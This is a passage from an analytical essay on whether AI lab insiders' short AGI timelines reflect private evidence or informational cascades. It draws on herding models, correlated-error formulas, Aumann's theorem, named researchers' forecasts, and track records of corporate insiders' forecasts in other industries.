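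They would also have to keep surveying people who leave. If half of the 16 non-believers in the first example quit within a year, the believers' share of the remaining staff would rise from 56% to 71%. A survey of current staff would show a large shift towards short timelines even if nobody had changed their mind.

Even a well-run test wouldn't show whether the last 6 points came from private evidence or from the influence of colleagues. Comparing staff who work with unreleased models with staff at the same company who don't would help, since both groups hear much the same opinions.

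The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same people repeatedly. It compared the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, rating how much AI will affect society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 points, but 15% of the 264 raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Two surveys of different people would have missed most of this movement. The panel is probably too small, however, to test the effect of joining a lab. If 3% of its 339 experts moved to one in a year, there would be only about ten people to study.

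The labs could do this more easily. A company could have an outside group ask every new employee for a few probabilities before their first day and again each year, then publish the averages. The averages would reveal no technical secrets, but no lab seems to have published anything like them. The nearest substitute is what employees remember, such as the mixed answers Shlegeris heard from lab staff about whether inside information had changed their minds.

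Forecasts from people who later leave would also be useful. If someone's timeline shortened because of a lasting technical fact, it should stay short after they leave. If it moves back towards outsiders' forecasts, the influence of colleagues is a more likely explanation, although the fact might also have gone out of date. The four former lab researchers in the 2025 interviews can't settle this, because nobody recorded what they expected before they joined.

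## How opinion spreads among colleagues

Once people join a lab, they read the same internal posts and notice which projects their most respected colleagues choose. If a thousand employees say that AGI is close, many of them may be repeating the conclusions of a few, so an outsider who counts them as a thousand separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

### How a cascade starts

In an informational cascade, people follow the visible choices of others and stop acting on their own evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes people who look at earlier decisions before making their own. This is sensible, since the people who decided earlier may know something. But everyone can end up copying instead of using what they know, which leaves the group worse off. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed a version simple enough to follow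 person by person in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Suppose a lab's staff decide one at a time whether to move to a project that is worth joining only if AGI is close. At the start, they think AGI is as likely to be close as not. Each person has a private clue, such as an experimental result, that points to the right answer 60% of the time. They can see what earlier colleagues chose but not the clues behind those choices, and they flip a coin if their evidence is evenly balanced.

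Ana goes first. She has only her own clue, so she follows it and is right 60% of the time.

Ben goes next, and he can infer Ana's clue from her choice. If his clue agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he flips a coin.

| Ana's clue | Ben's clue | Probability | Both choose right | Both choose wrong | They split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 36% | 36% | – | – |
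| Right | Wrong | 24% | 12% | – | 12% |
| Wrong | Right | 24% | – | 12% | 12% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16% | – | 16% | – |
| Total | | 100% | 48% | 28% | 24% |

Cara chooses next. If Ana and Ben made the same choice, their agreement is about 1.7 times (48/28) as probable if they are right as if they are wrong. Cara's own clue has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 (60/40), so she should copy them even if her clue points the other way. Nobody can then infer her clue from her choice, so the fourth person faces the same decision and copies too, as does everybody after that. If Ana and Ben split, their choices cancel out and Cara has only her own clue to go on, as Ana did.

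After each split, the next two people face the same chances, so the probability of ending in a wrong cascade is 0.28 + 0.24 × 0.28 + 0.24² × 0.28 and so on, which adds up to 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. After ten people, fewer than one group in a thousand has avoided a cascade.

Everyone in this story acts sensibly, yet the group is right only 63% of the time, barely more often than Ana alone. If 100 people had instead written down their clues and taken a majority vote, they would have been right about 98% of the time. An outsider who starts at 50% should move to 63% after seeing a thousand people in a cascade, the same as after seeing only Ana and Ben agree.

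### Does the model fit a lab?

Lab staff can usually discuss their evidence as well as watch each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared their model with one in which people see all the earlier clues. People in that version still sometimes act against their own clue, but everyone after them can see it, so a long enough run of contrary evidence changes everyone's mind. A lab whose staff share results freely is closer to this version.

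Secrecy between teams makes a cascade more likely. An employee who can't see a restricted project's results may still see that several respected researchers have moved to it, which is the situation Cara was in.

Another objection is that a timeline is a probability, not a yes-or-no choice. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) discusses the same objection about investors. In the basic model, herds disappear if investors choose how much to invest rather than only whether to invest, presumably because the amount reveals how strong each investor's evidence is. But Chari and Kehoe found that herds return if investors can also choose when to act. By analogy, a colleague who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2029 reveals more than one who only changes teams, so staff who share their probabilities should be less prone to cascades than staff who only see who works on what.

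A pure cascade is therefore an extreme case. Thirty years after the original papers, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues concluded in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2024) that watching others can help a group pool its information efficiently or stop the group from learning at all.

### How many independent opinions a group is worth

Even colleagues who think for themselves will make some of the same mistakes, because they rely on the same data and have heard the same arguments. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of such sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit them with this formula:

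effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

n is the number of people, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The formula assumes everyone is equally accurate and every pair's errors are equally correlated.

| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
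| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Colleagues' errors are partly shared and partly individual. Averaging many opinions cancels out the individual parts but not the shared part, so the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between people's errors. For example, suppose each employee's AGI date is typically wrong by ten years. The average of 100 independent dates would typically be wrong by one year. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be wrong by about 4.6 years, and asking another 900 people would reduce the error by only about a month.

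Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call this result surprising. It also means that someone who thinks differently can add more information than many additional colleagues. If the errors of 100 lab employees have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the employees count for about two independent forecasters. Adding 900 more employees barely changes that number, but adding two equally accurate outsiders whose errors are independent doubles it to about four.

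Nobody seems to have measured r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for lab staff. Doing so would take many forecasts on questions that have since been settled. In other fields, experts agree closely. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Correlations in other studies were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures probably overstate r because they compare judgments rather than errors, and two good forecasters will agree partly because both are close to the truth. Still, an r of 0.2 doesn't seem too high for a lab, where people share data and software and eat together.

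### What experiments found

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between attempts, they saw the group's average answer, everyone's previous answers, or no one else's answers, depending on the question.

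When students could see other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the group's narrower range of answers. An outsider might have trusted the students more after they had seen each other's answers, because they were confident and agreed closely.

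The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average, but this was probably due to the choice of questions. Most first guesses were too low, while a few enormous ones pulled the average far too high. On the murder question, the true answer was 198, the median guess was 170 and the average was 838. Students who moved towards the average were therefore often moving in the right direction.

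Later research disputes the idea that social influence is generally harmful. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the Zurich results with a simple mathematical model and found that influence could help or harm, depending on how varied and how accurate the group was at the start. Becker and Brackbill ran an online experiment in which groups with different communication patterns estimated quantities such as the calories in food (Northwestern University, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*). Groups became more accurate if everyone had similar influence and less accurate if communication centred on a few people. Centola's *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022) also identifies centralisation as the key property of a network.

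A frontier lab looks risky by that standard, because its chief executive and a few senior scientists write essays that the whole company reads, and they also decide who gets the chips.

But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralised influence sometimes makes group estimates more accurate. It tends to help when a few first guesses are wildly too high, because it reduces their effect on the result. AGI forecasts often look like this, since some researchers name dates a century away. However, taking the median also limits the effect of extreme dates, without centralised influence. The paper's theory also assumes that the influential person is no different from anyone else in the group, whereas a lab's leaders are unusually committed to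 the idea that AGI is coming.

These experiments leave out argument and authority, which both matter in a lab. The Zurich students sat in separate cubicles and saw only numbers, so nobody could change a colleague's mind with a good argument. They also had no boss to please, and Lorenz and colleagues mention that authority and group pressure might add to the effects they found. The students learned the right answer at the end of each question, while lab staff must wait years to learn whether their predicted AGI dates were right.

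### What is known about opinion inside labs

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reports that OpenAI's staff used to vote every year on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely, and half the lab thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Staff mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond. The wide spread is decent evidence that OpenAI wasn't in a cascade about timelines then, though it was a much smaller company and hadn't yet released GPT-3. Any later results would be very useful to outsiders, especially if they showed the spread narrowing after particular experiments.

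Other details from Hao's reporting suggest some pressure to agree. The Next Web (2020) notes that OpenAI tied pay to how well employees adhered to its charter, which sets out the company's plan for AGI, and that Hao found the company obsessed with secrecy and loyalty. Rewarding people for following the charter isn't the same as rewarding short timelines, but an employee who thought AGI was 60 years away might well have kept quiet.

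More recent accounts describe broad agreement across companies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, describes this agreement in *The San Francisco Consensus*. He writes that the people leading AI development disagree about many things, including regulation and how dangerous AI is, but that most believe larger models will keep driving progress, AI will bring enormous benefits, and timelines are shorter than expected. He adds that many experts now expect superintelligence within two to five years.

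Schmidt explained the name in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He said that everyone in San Francisco believes this, then added "everyone I know, anyway". The qualification matters because a former head of Google mostly meets a narrow range of people. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) uses the essay as an example of how debates about AI's future tend to stay within communities of like-minded people.

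Schmidt is well connected and finds the consensus persuasive, but his own timeline is about twice as long. RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that many builders thought AI could transform the world in about three years, while he estimated about six.

If opinion spreads across companies, an outsider can't treat OpenAI's staff and Anthropic's staff as two independent groups. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and employees of both companies live in the same city and hear some of the same gossip. Suppose each lab has 1,000 employees, and the errors of any two employees at the same lab have a correlation of 0.2. Each lab's opinion then provides about as much evidence as five independent people would. Together, the two labs would provide as much as ten people if their errors were unrelated, but still only about five if the correlation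 between labs were also 0.2.

Colleagues who agree that AGI is close still disagree about why and about what to do, so conformity isn't complete. Anthropic's researchers gave METR different explanations for the company's faster progress, and staff at both labs disagree about whether to stop training new models.

A betting market inside a lab could give a clearer picture, since employees would have a reason to act on private evidence that their colleagues had missed. But Chari and Kehoe think the argument that visible prices prevent herding is less conclusive than it looks. No lab seems to have published prices from an internal market on AGI.

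### Telling good data from a cascade

Lab staff can fairly reply that they agree because they have seen the same good data and argued about it openly. A hundred engineers who watched the same training run will agree, correctly, about how it went. One engineer's account may be enough to establish that, and asking the other ninety-nine adds little.

The effective number tells us how many independent typical members a group is worth, but not how accurate a typical member is. Suppose 100 insiders are each typically wrong by three years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average would typically be wrong by about 2.1 years. The average of twenty independent outsiders, each typically wrong by ten years, would do about as well, at 2.2 years. If insiders really know that much more than outsiders, their average can be just as accurate even when their errors are highly correlated.

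To tell shared knowledge from copying, one would need to watch how opinions form:

| What to check | If staff share good data | If staff copy each other |
|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts made before any discussion | Already fairly close together | Far apart, then closer after discussion |
| Forecasts after a new result | People who saw the result move first | Few people move until a respected colleague does |
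| The reasons people give | Specific results | What other people at the lab think |

None of these checks is conclusive on its own. Forecasts might start close together because the lab hired people who already agreed, and they might converge after discussion because somebody made a good argument. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that a small piece of public news can reverse a cascade, since everyone in one knows that it rests on little evidence. If a lab's staff ignored a year of mixed internal results and then all changed their minds after one announcement, that would look more like a cascade than if their forecasts had shifted a little every month.

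Dated forecasts make such changes visible. Irpan's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020) compares his 2015 and 2020 forecasts for AI that could match people at almost all economically valuable work. The date by which he gave this a 10% chance moved from 2045 to 2035, and his 50% date moved from 2050 to 2045, while his 90% date stayed at 2070. He warned readers not to expect an argument for the particular years he chose. To separate the effect of evidence from the influence of colleagues, a lab would need its staff to record forecasts privately before seeing an important result, after seeing it but before discussing it, and again after the discussion. The change between the first two forecasts would come mostly from the result, and any later change mostly from colleagues. Even a change that comes from a real result can be a mistake, as it probably was when the Dota bot led some OpenAI staff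 to expect AGI sooner.

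## Why equally informed insiders disagree

People who have led research at frontier labs disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether present methods can produce it, even though hiring and colleagues' influence on one another should make insiders' opinions more alike. If they have seen similar evidence, greater disagreement among them suggests that the evidence is weaker.

### Aumann's theorem

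Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things, their new probabilities for an event must be equal whenever those new probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on without end.

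Suppose two lab employees, Dev and Ella, both start by estimating a 20% chance that AI will do all the research engineering at their lab by the end of 2029. Dev sees a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so he raises his estimate to 43%. Ella sees an unrelated result that is half as likely if the claim is true, so she lowers hers to 11%. They then tell each other only their new estimates. Each can work out from these how strong the other's evidence was. Together, the two results are 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so both employees move to 27% without revealing what they saw.

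The theorem makes strong assumptions. Dev and Ella must start with the same probability, reason correctly from what they see, and know that the other does too. They must also be talking about the same event.

Lab leaders probably break all of these assumptions. Someone who thought that language models lack something essential started with a much lower probability of short timelines than someone who bet a career on scaling. People misread results, as some OpenAI staff probably did with the Dota bot. Public figures define AGI differently and usually give a range of years without a probability, and a rival who hears "two to three years" can't tell how much of it is salesmanship.

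Different starting beliefs matter most, because they can keep two people apart even after they have read all the same files:

| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Someone who started at 50% | Someone who started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 changes both people's estimates a lot but still leaves them 49 percentage points apart. Only overwhelming evidence would bring them close. So if well-informed people still disagree widely, they probably don't share a secret that would convince any reasonable person, though they may share one that should change an outsider's mind somewhat.

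This reasoning applies only to people who have the same data, and rival labs hide theirs from each other. The best example is therefore a disagreement within one company, such as the one in OpenAI's staff vote around 2020, where employees' estimates of when AGI would arrive differed widely.

### What five well-known researchers expect

| Person | Latest dated view | Access at the time |
|---|---|---|
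| Dario Amodei | June 2026: "powerful AI" is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Yes, as head of Anthropic |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026: AGI in two to three years | Yes, as head of Google DeepMind |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025: five to 20 years until AI learns as well as a person | Only to his own start-up's work, since he left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025: AGI in about ten years | No, but he joined Anthropic in May 2026 |
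| Yann LeCun | Late 2025: language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence | Partial, as he was leaving Meta |

Amodei gave his estimate in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He uses "powerful AI" to mean a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In September he added that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason progress had sped up since the summer.

Hassabis has shortened his AGI forecast quickly, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he said two to three. In those last four months, the middle of his range moved from about mid-2030 to about spring 2029. The report links the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery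 company he also runs, so some of his private evidence is of a kind that Amodei doesn't have.

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called his own timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions (Fortune, 2025). He compared agents to interns who mostly couldn't do the job yet because they lacked intelligence and context (Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*). But within two months he had gone from calling agents "slop" to "alien tools" (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). By March 2026 he hadn't written a line of code in months, according to Ma (2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). All of this happened before he had access to a lab's private models. He joined Anthropic's pretraining team that May (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*)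 and doesn't seem to have given a new AGI date since.

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month after he left OpenAI. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, summarises what he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. More data and computing power would still improve models, he said, but would be unlikely to produce leaps as fundamental as those of the past decade. He thought one of the deepest problems was that models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. According to *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026), SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and was trying to overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to a user in real time.

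Other researchers have left to try different approaches. LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. His access at Meta was narrower than his title suggests, because other teams built Meta's later language models. David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, left in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience instead of from human text.

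Founders have a financial reason to tell investors that the established method will fall short. Still, these three emphasise different missing ingredients. If private results at the big labs had revealed one clear barrier, people who left would be more likely to agree on what it was.

Only Amodei and Hassabis could see a frontier lab's current results when they gave the views in the table, and their forecasts are fairly close. The sceptical views came from people with less access or none. This may be because the private data supports short timelines, or because doubters are more likely to leave the labs. The dates also matter, since the sceptical views are from late 2025 and much public evidence has appeared since then. Karpathy's next forecast would be unusually informative, because he publicly predicted a long timeline shortly before he joined a lab.

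### Which disagreements lab data could settle

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's timeline. A lab's data can settle some cruxes much better than others. The time limits below are rough.

| Crux | Can lab data settle it? | Useful data | How far ahead it helps | Why it stops there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good will the next model be? | Largely | Pretraining loss, early tests | 3 to 9 months | Researchers haven't yet chosen the methods for the model after that |
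| Will pretraining and RL keep bringing gains? | Largely | Scaling experiments | One or two generations of models | The ceiling is hard to see until training gets close to it |
| How much does AI speed up research now? | Largely | Work records, chip use, unreleased models' scores | A few months | Later agents will take on different work |
| Will the acceleration compound? | Partly | Research speed over several models | Perhaps a year | There are only a few models to compare |
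| Will chips or experiments limit it? | Partly | Chip contracts, waiting times for experiments | One to two years | No lab has yet had so much research labour per chip |
| Is an essential ability missing? | Hardly | Records of models' failures | The next release or two | Nobody can test for a gap that nobody has thought of |
| How fast will the economy adopt AI? | Hardly | Sales, customers' usage | A few quarters | Customers must reorganise their own work |
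| Will governments slow AI down? | Hardly | Company plans, talks with officials | Weeks or months | Politicians and voters decide |
| Will something interrupt the supply of chips? | Hardly | Orders, chips in stock | A few months | Wars and earthquakes start outside the company |
| What counts as AGI? | Hardly | None | No time at all | People choose the definition |

Kaplan notes that labs rarely share data such as their pretraining losses, so outsiders can argue for years about questions that an insider could answer quickly.

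Compounding is harder to judge, even with full access. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at today's pace, and AI speeds up research by the same factor after each year's worth of progress. The milestone will take about 6.8 years to reach if that factor is 1.1, 5 years if it is 1.2, and just under 3 if it is 1.5. But the first year's worth of progress takes 12 months in every case, and the second takes 10.9, 10 or 8 months. To tell 1.1 from 1.2, a lab would have to notice a difference of about four weeks in a quantity it can measure only roughly. Even METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall acceleration was much less precise than that. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when something happens.

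How much chips contribute to faster research depends partly on how their effect is counted. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR didn't rule out extra compute for *experiments*. He calculates that having twice as much experiment compute as the trend predicts would make Anthropic's progress 1.24 times as fast, with no additional help from AI. He thinks some increase above the trend is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive should give them more chips.

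Anthropic's managers presumably know how many chips go to experiments, so they can easily settle this part of the dispute. They are less likely to know what doubling that number again would do. A lab could find out by giving extra chips to randomly chosen teams for a few months and comparing the results. The answer would hold for today's mix of people, agents and chips, but perhaps not for a mix with ten times as many agents.

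Sutskever and LeCun's main disagreement with people who expect AGI soon is about which abilities models still lack. A lab can study a known weakness. For example, it could measure how much practice each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job, compare that with how much a person needs, and watch whether the gap shrinks. But a model could pass every test the lab has and still fail at something nobody thought to test.

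Wiblin considers the difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Clean work has clear instructions and a clear right answer. He says the best attempts to measure the difference are odd experiments such as a simulated vending-machine business, a group of agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers. Much of this evidence is public. Labs have more data on the clean tasks they use for training, so their staff may know little more than outsiders about how well AI does messy work, which is the kind sceptics doubt it can do.

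Adoption matters to people who define AGI by its economic effects. A lab can see its sales every day, but a sales trend is a poor guide to the economy. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast in mid-2026 that it would have equalled world GDP in 2028 if the trend had continued. Growth has to slow before then, but a lab can't tell from its accounts when it will. Even Anthropic seems to have underestimated its growth.

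Political decisions could change the date as much as any technical fact. In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. In June he had given the same length of time for scaling laws to produce powerful AI, so by his own figures a successful slowdown could double the wait. Insiders can't predict these decisions from their data, and they disagree about what should happen. Amodei wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI's self-improvement, while Hassabis argued in October that rushing to legislate before people understand the technology would almost certainly produce bad rules. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei considers a pause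 infeasible and undesirable.

Chip supply is similar. An executive knows which chips the company has and which it has on order, but has no special knowledge of whether a war or an earthquake will close a factory in Taiwan. The chips already in data centres would keep working, so research would probably slow rather than stop.

Some apparent disagreements are only about words. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻, while Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, describes it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The second sounds easier to achieve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks we are evidently in the "early stages of the singularity" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). Someone could accept every fact he cites and still reject the label. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean when they give a timeline,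 from the development of a particular ability to human extinction. Two people whose timelines seem to differ by ten years may find that they agree once they give dates for the same milestone.

### Do insiders disagree mostly about what their data can't settle?

If equally informed insiders disagree mainly about what near-term progress will lead to, their forecasts should mostly agree about the near future and diverge after it. Suppose two employees both give a 60% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. One thinks AGI would then have an 80% chance of arriving within another year. The other thinks 20%, because she expects AI to lack experience of messy work. Ignoring other routes to AGI, the first employee gives a 48% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, and the second gives 12%.

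New data from inside the lab could widen this gap. If it raises both employees' confidence that AI will automate research from 60% to 80%, their forecasts for AGI by the end of 2029 rise to 64% and 16%. Both are right to raise their forecasts, but they are now 48 points apart instead of 36, because the data was about whether AI will automate research and they disagree about what would follow if it did.

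The AI Futures Project used METR's findings on Anthropic to forecast that AI will be better than people at AI research in 2027. It also put a 35% to 65% chance on AI matching or beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year. Tadepalli replied that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often doubt the step from there to expert-level AI in other fields, because they think AI will still need data from those fields that is slow to collect, and METR measured nothing that should change their minds about that.

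People without private data disagree about the same step. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower progress, recorded a debate in November 2026. They mainly disagreed about whether AI would improve fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave this more than a 50% chance and Erdil about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil, whose median date for full automation was 2040, would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of four to move from 20% to 50%. Neither works at a frontier lab, so a gap this large doesn't require one side to have private information.

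There is good evidence against this explanation, though. Anthropic's researchers gave METR differing reasons for the company's faster progress, even though that is a question about the present that its data should largely answer. They may have differed because nobody had tested how fast they would work without AI. People also interpret the same numbers differently. Tadepalli infers a speed-up of only about 1.3 times in OpenAI researchers' labour from what they said they would give up to keep the best agents, which is lower than a simple reading of the headcount answer suggests.

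Labs may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. Tadepalli thinks Google DeepMind's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic's. He adds that DeepMind's public models have largely caught up with its rivals' even though its internal models were apparently weaker, which would be odd if AI-assisted research already determined which lab was ahead. If Hassabis and Amodei could compare their companies' records, they might settle some of the disagreement within a week.

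Karpathy's change of mind about agents is another counterexample. He disagreed with the enthusiasts about something better tools could demonstrate, and two months of public progress persuaded him. Hassabis's forecast also moved by more than a year between June and October, too quickly for the disagreement to rest only on fixed starting beliefs. Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

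Disagreement over unanswerable questions explains the gap between forecasts of 2028 and 2040 better than it explains disputes about next year. Two insiders who argue about how fast their lab will move in 2027 could probably narrow their disagreement by sharing data and running a few experiments. But if one of them thinks language models will never learn as flexibly as people, the same data might not change her 2040 forecast at all.

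## How insiders' forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 until 2030. But people with private data have also forecast temperatures, product launches, company profits and the results of medical trials, and the outcomes of most of those forecasts are now known.

### Four famous cases

The best-known success is Exxon's forecasting of global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, compares all 16 known projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% were consistent with what happened. The paper also calculates skill scores, which measure how much smaller a projection's error was than the error from assuming no warming. Exxon's own models scored 72% to 75% on average, so their errors were typically about a quarter as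 large as the error from assuming no warming.

However, 18 projections by academic and government scientists did about as well as Exxon's. Their average skill was 69%, and they projected 0.19°C of warming per decade, compared with Exxon's 0.20°C. Not all of Exxon's work was secret. Academics helped to produce 11 of the 12 projections from the company's own models, and the most accurate one appeared in a scientific publication in 1985. An outsider who read the public research could therefore have forecast warming as well as Exxon could. Relying on Exxon's chief executive would have led to a much worse forecast, because in 1999 he dismissed such projections as resting on "completely unproven climate models" or speculation.

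Self-driving car companies had private records of their cars' mileage and failures, but most of the launch dates they announced were too early. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the company's self-driving cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, about three years late. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers by 2021, but it never launched them. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, but none did so that year.

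Carmakers also had reasons to sound optimistic. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a 2025 article by Benjamin Todd, one person thought it reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars would be in five years. Another replied that the industry might exaggerate to win subsidies and political support.

Intel's delay with its 10-nanometre manufacturing process is harder to blame on publicity, since the company had customers waiting and lost business when it was late. In July 2015 Intel said its first 10-nanometre chips would arrive in the second half of 2017, which was already a delay, but it didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019. Its engineers could measure how many working chips came off the line, and they had decades of experience with earlier processes. But Intel was trying to fit in far more transistors than in a normal step, and that experience was a poor guide to how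 long it would take.

Wilbur Wright made the opposite mistake and was too pessimistic. In 1908 he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wright had some of the best gliding data in the world when he made his forecast, but that summer's glider had produced much less lift than he expected. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes and soon had much better data. His private evidence about the glider was accurate, but it was a poor guide to when people would fly, much as OpenAI's flat training losses would have been a poor guide to AI progress at the end of 2025.

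These four cases aren't a random sample. People remember Wright's doubts because he went on to fly, and journalists uncovered Exxon's documents because they contradicted the company's public statements. A firm whose internal forecasts were about as good as everyone else's rarely makes the news. Finding out how often private data helps requires studies that compare many forecasts, including unremarkable ones.

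### Company managers and outside analysts

Forecasts of company earnings provide a much larger sample. Managers of listed companies often publish a forecast of annual earnings, called guidance, and analysts at banks and brokers publish their own. Managers can see orders, costs and plans that analysts can't, and within a year or so everyone learns whose forecast was closer.

Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared the two groups' forecasts of annual earnings per share. The winner depended on what drove a company's earnings:

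| What mattered most to earnings | Example | Who was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by managers that outsiders struggle to anticipate | Unusually large inventories, spare capacity or a loss | Managers |
| Conditions across the industry | Earnings that move with competitors' earnings | Neither |
| The wider economy | Earnings that move with GDP or energy costs | Analysts |

For example, a company with too much unsold stock might cut prices, slow production or write off the stock. Each choice affects earnings differently, and the managers know which one they are leaning towards. But an airline's managers have no private information about next year's oil price.

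This explains why managers had no advantage when the economy mattered most, but not why they did worse than analysts, since managers can read the same economic forecasts. Perhaps they were too focused on their own company to give those forecasts enough weight.

The industry result may be the most relevant to AI. A lab employee who predicts when *any* company will build AGI is forecasting an industry, and managers predicted industry outcomes only as well as analysts did. The comparison is imperfect because a few labs lead AI development, so each knows about a larger share of the frontier than a typical company knows about its industry. Still, the result suggests that an employee should be more confident about their own lab's next model than about the field.

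Managers' private knowledge can also help them predict how an outside event will affect their company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) reports that managers' relative accuracy rose during downturns, and attributes this to their being better able to tell how a downturn will affect their own earnings. Similarly, a lab's staff may not know whether there will be a chip shortage, but if one starts, they should be able to predict how much it will slow their research.

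Older research by Jaggi also found that the advantage varied by industry. Managers forecast better than analysts in chemicals and in services such as transport and recreation, but about as well as analysts at utilities and banks. Regulators often set utilities' prices, and banks' earnings depend partly on interest rates, so managers there may have had less useful private information. Jaggi studied forecasts that managers chose to publish. Managers who felt unsure may have stayed quiet, so the published forecasts may have been better than managers' forecasts in general.

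Some of what looks like superior knowledge may just be the advantage of forecasting later. Jaggi found that managers did especially well when they published after the analysts. CFA Institute's *Research Analysts Add Value* (2017) describes a study by a Czech investment firm in which analysts were right more often than managers when the analysts forecast after the latest results or guidance.

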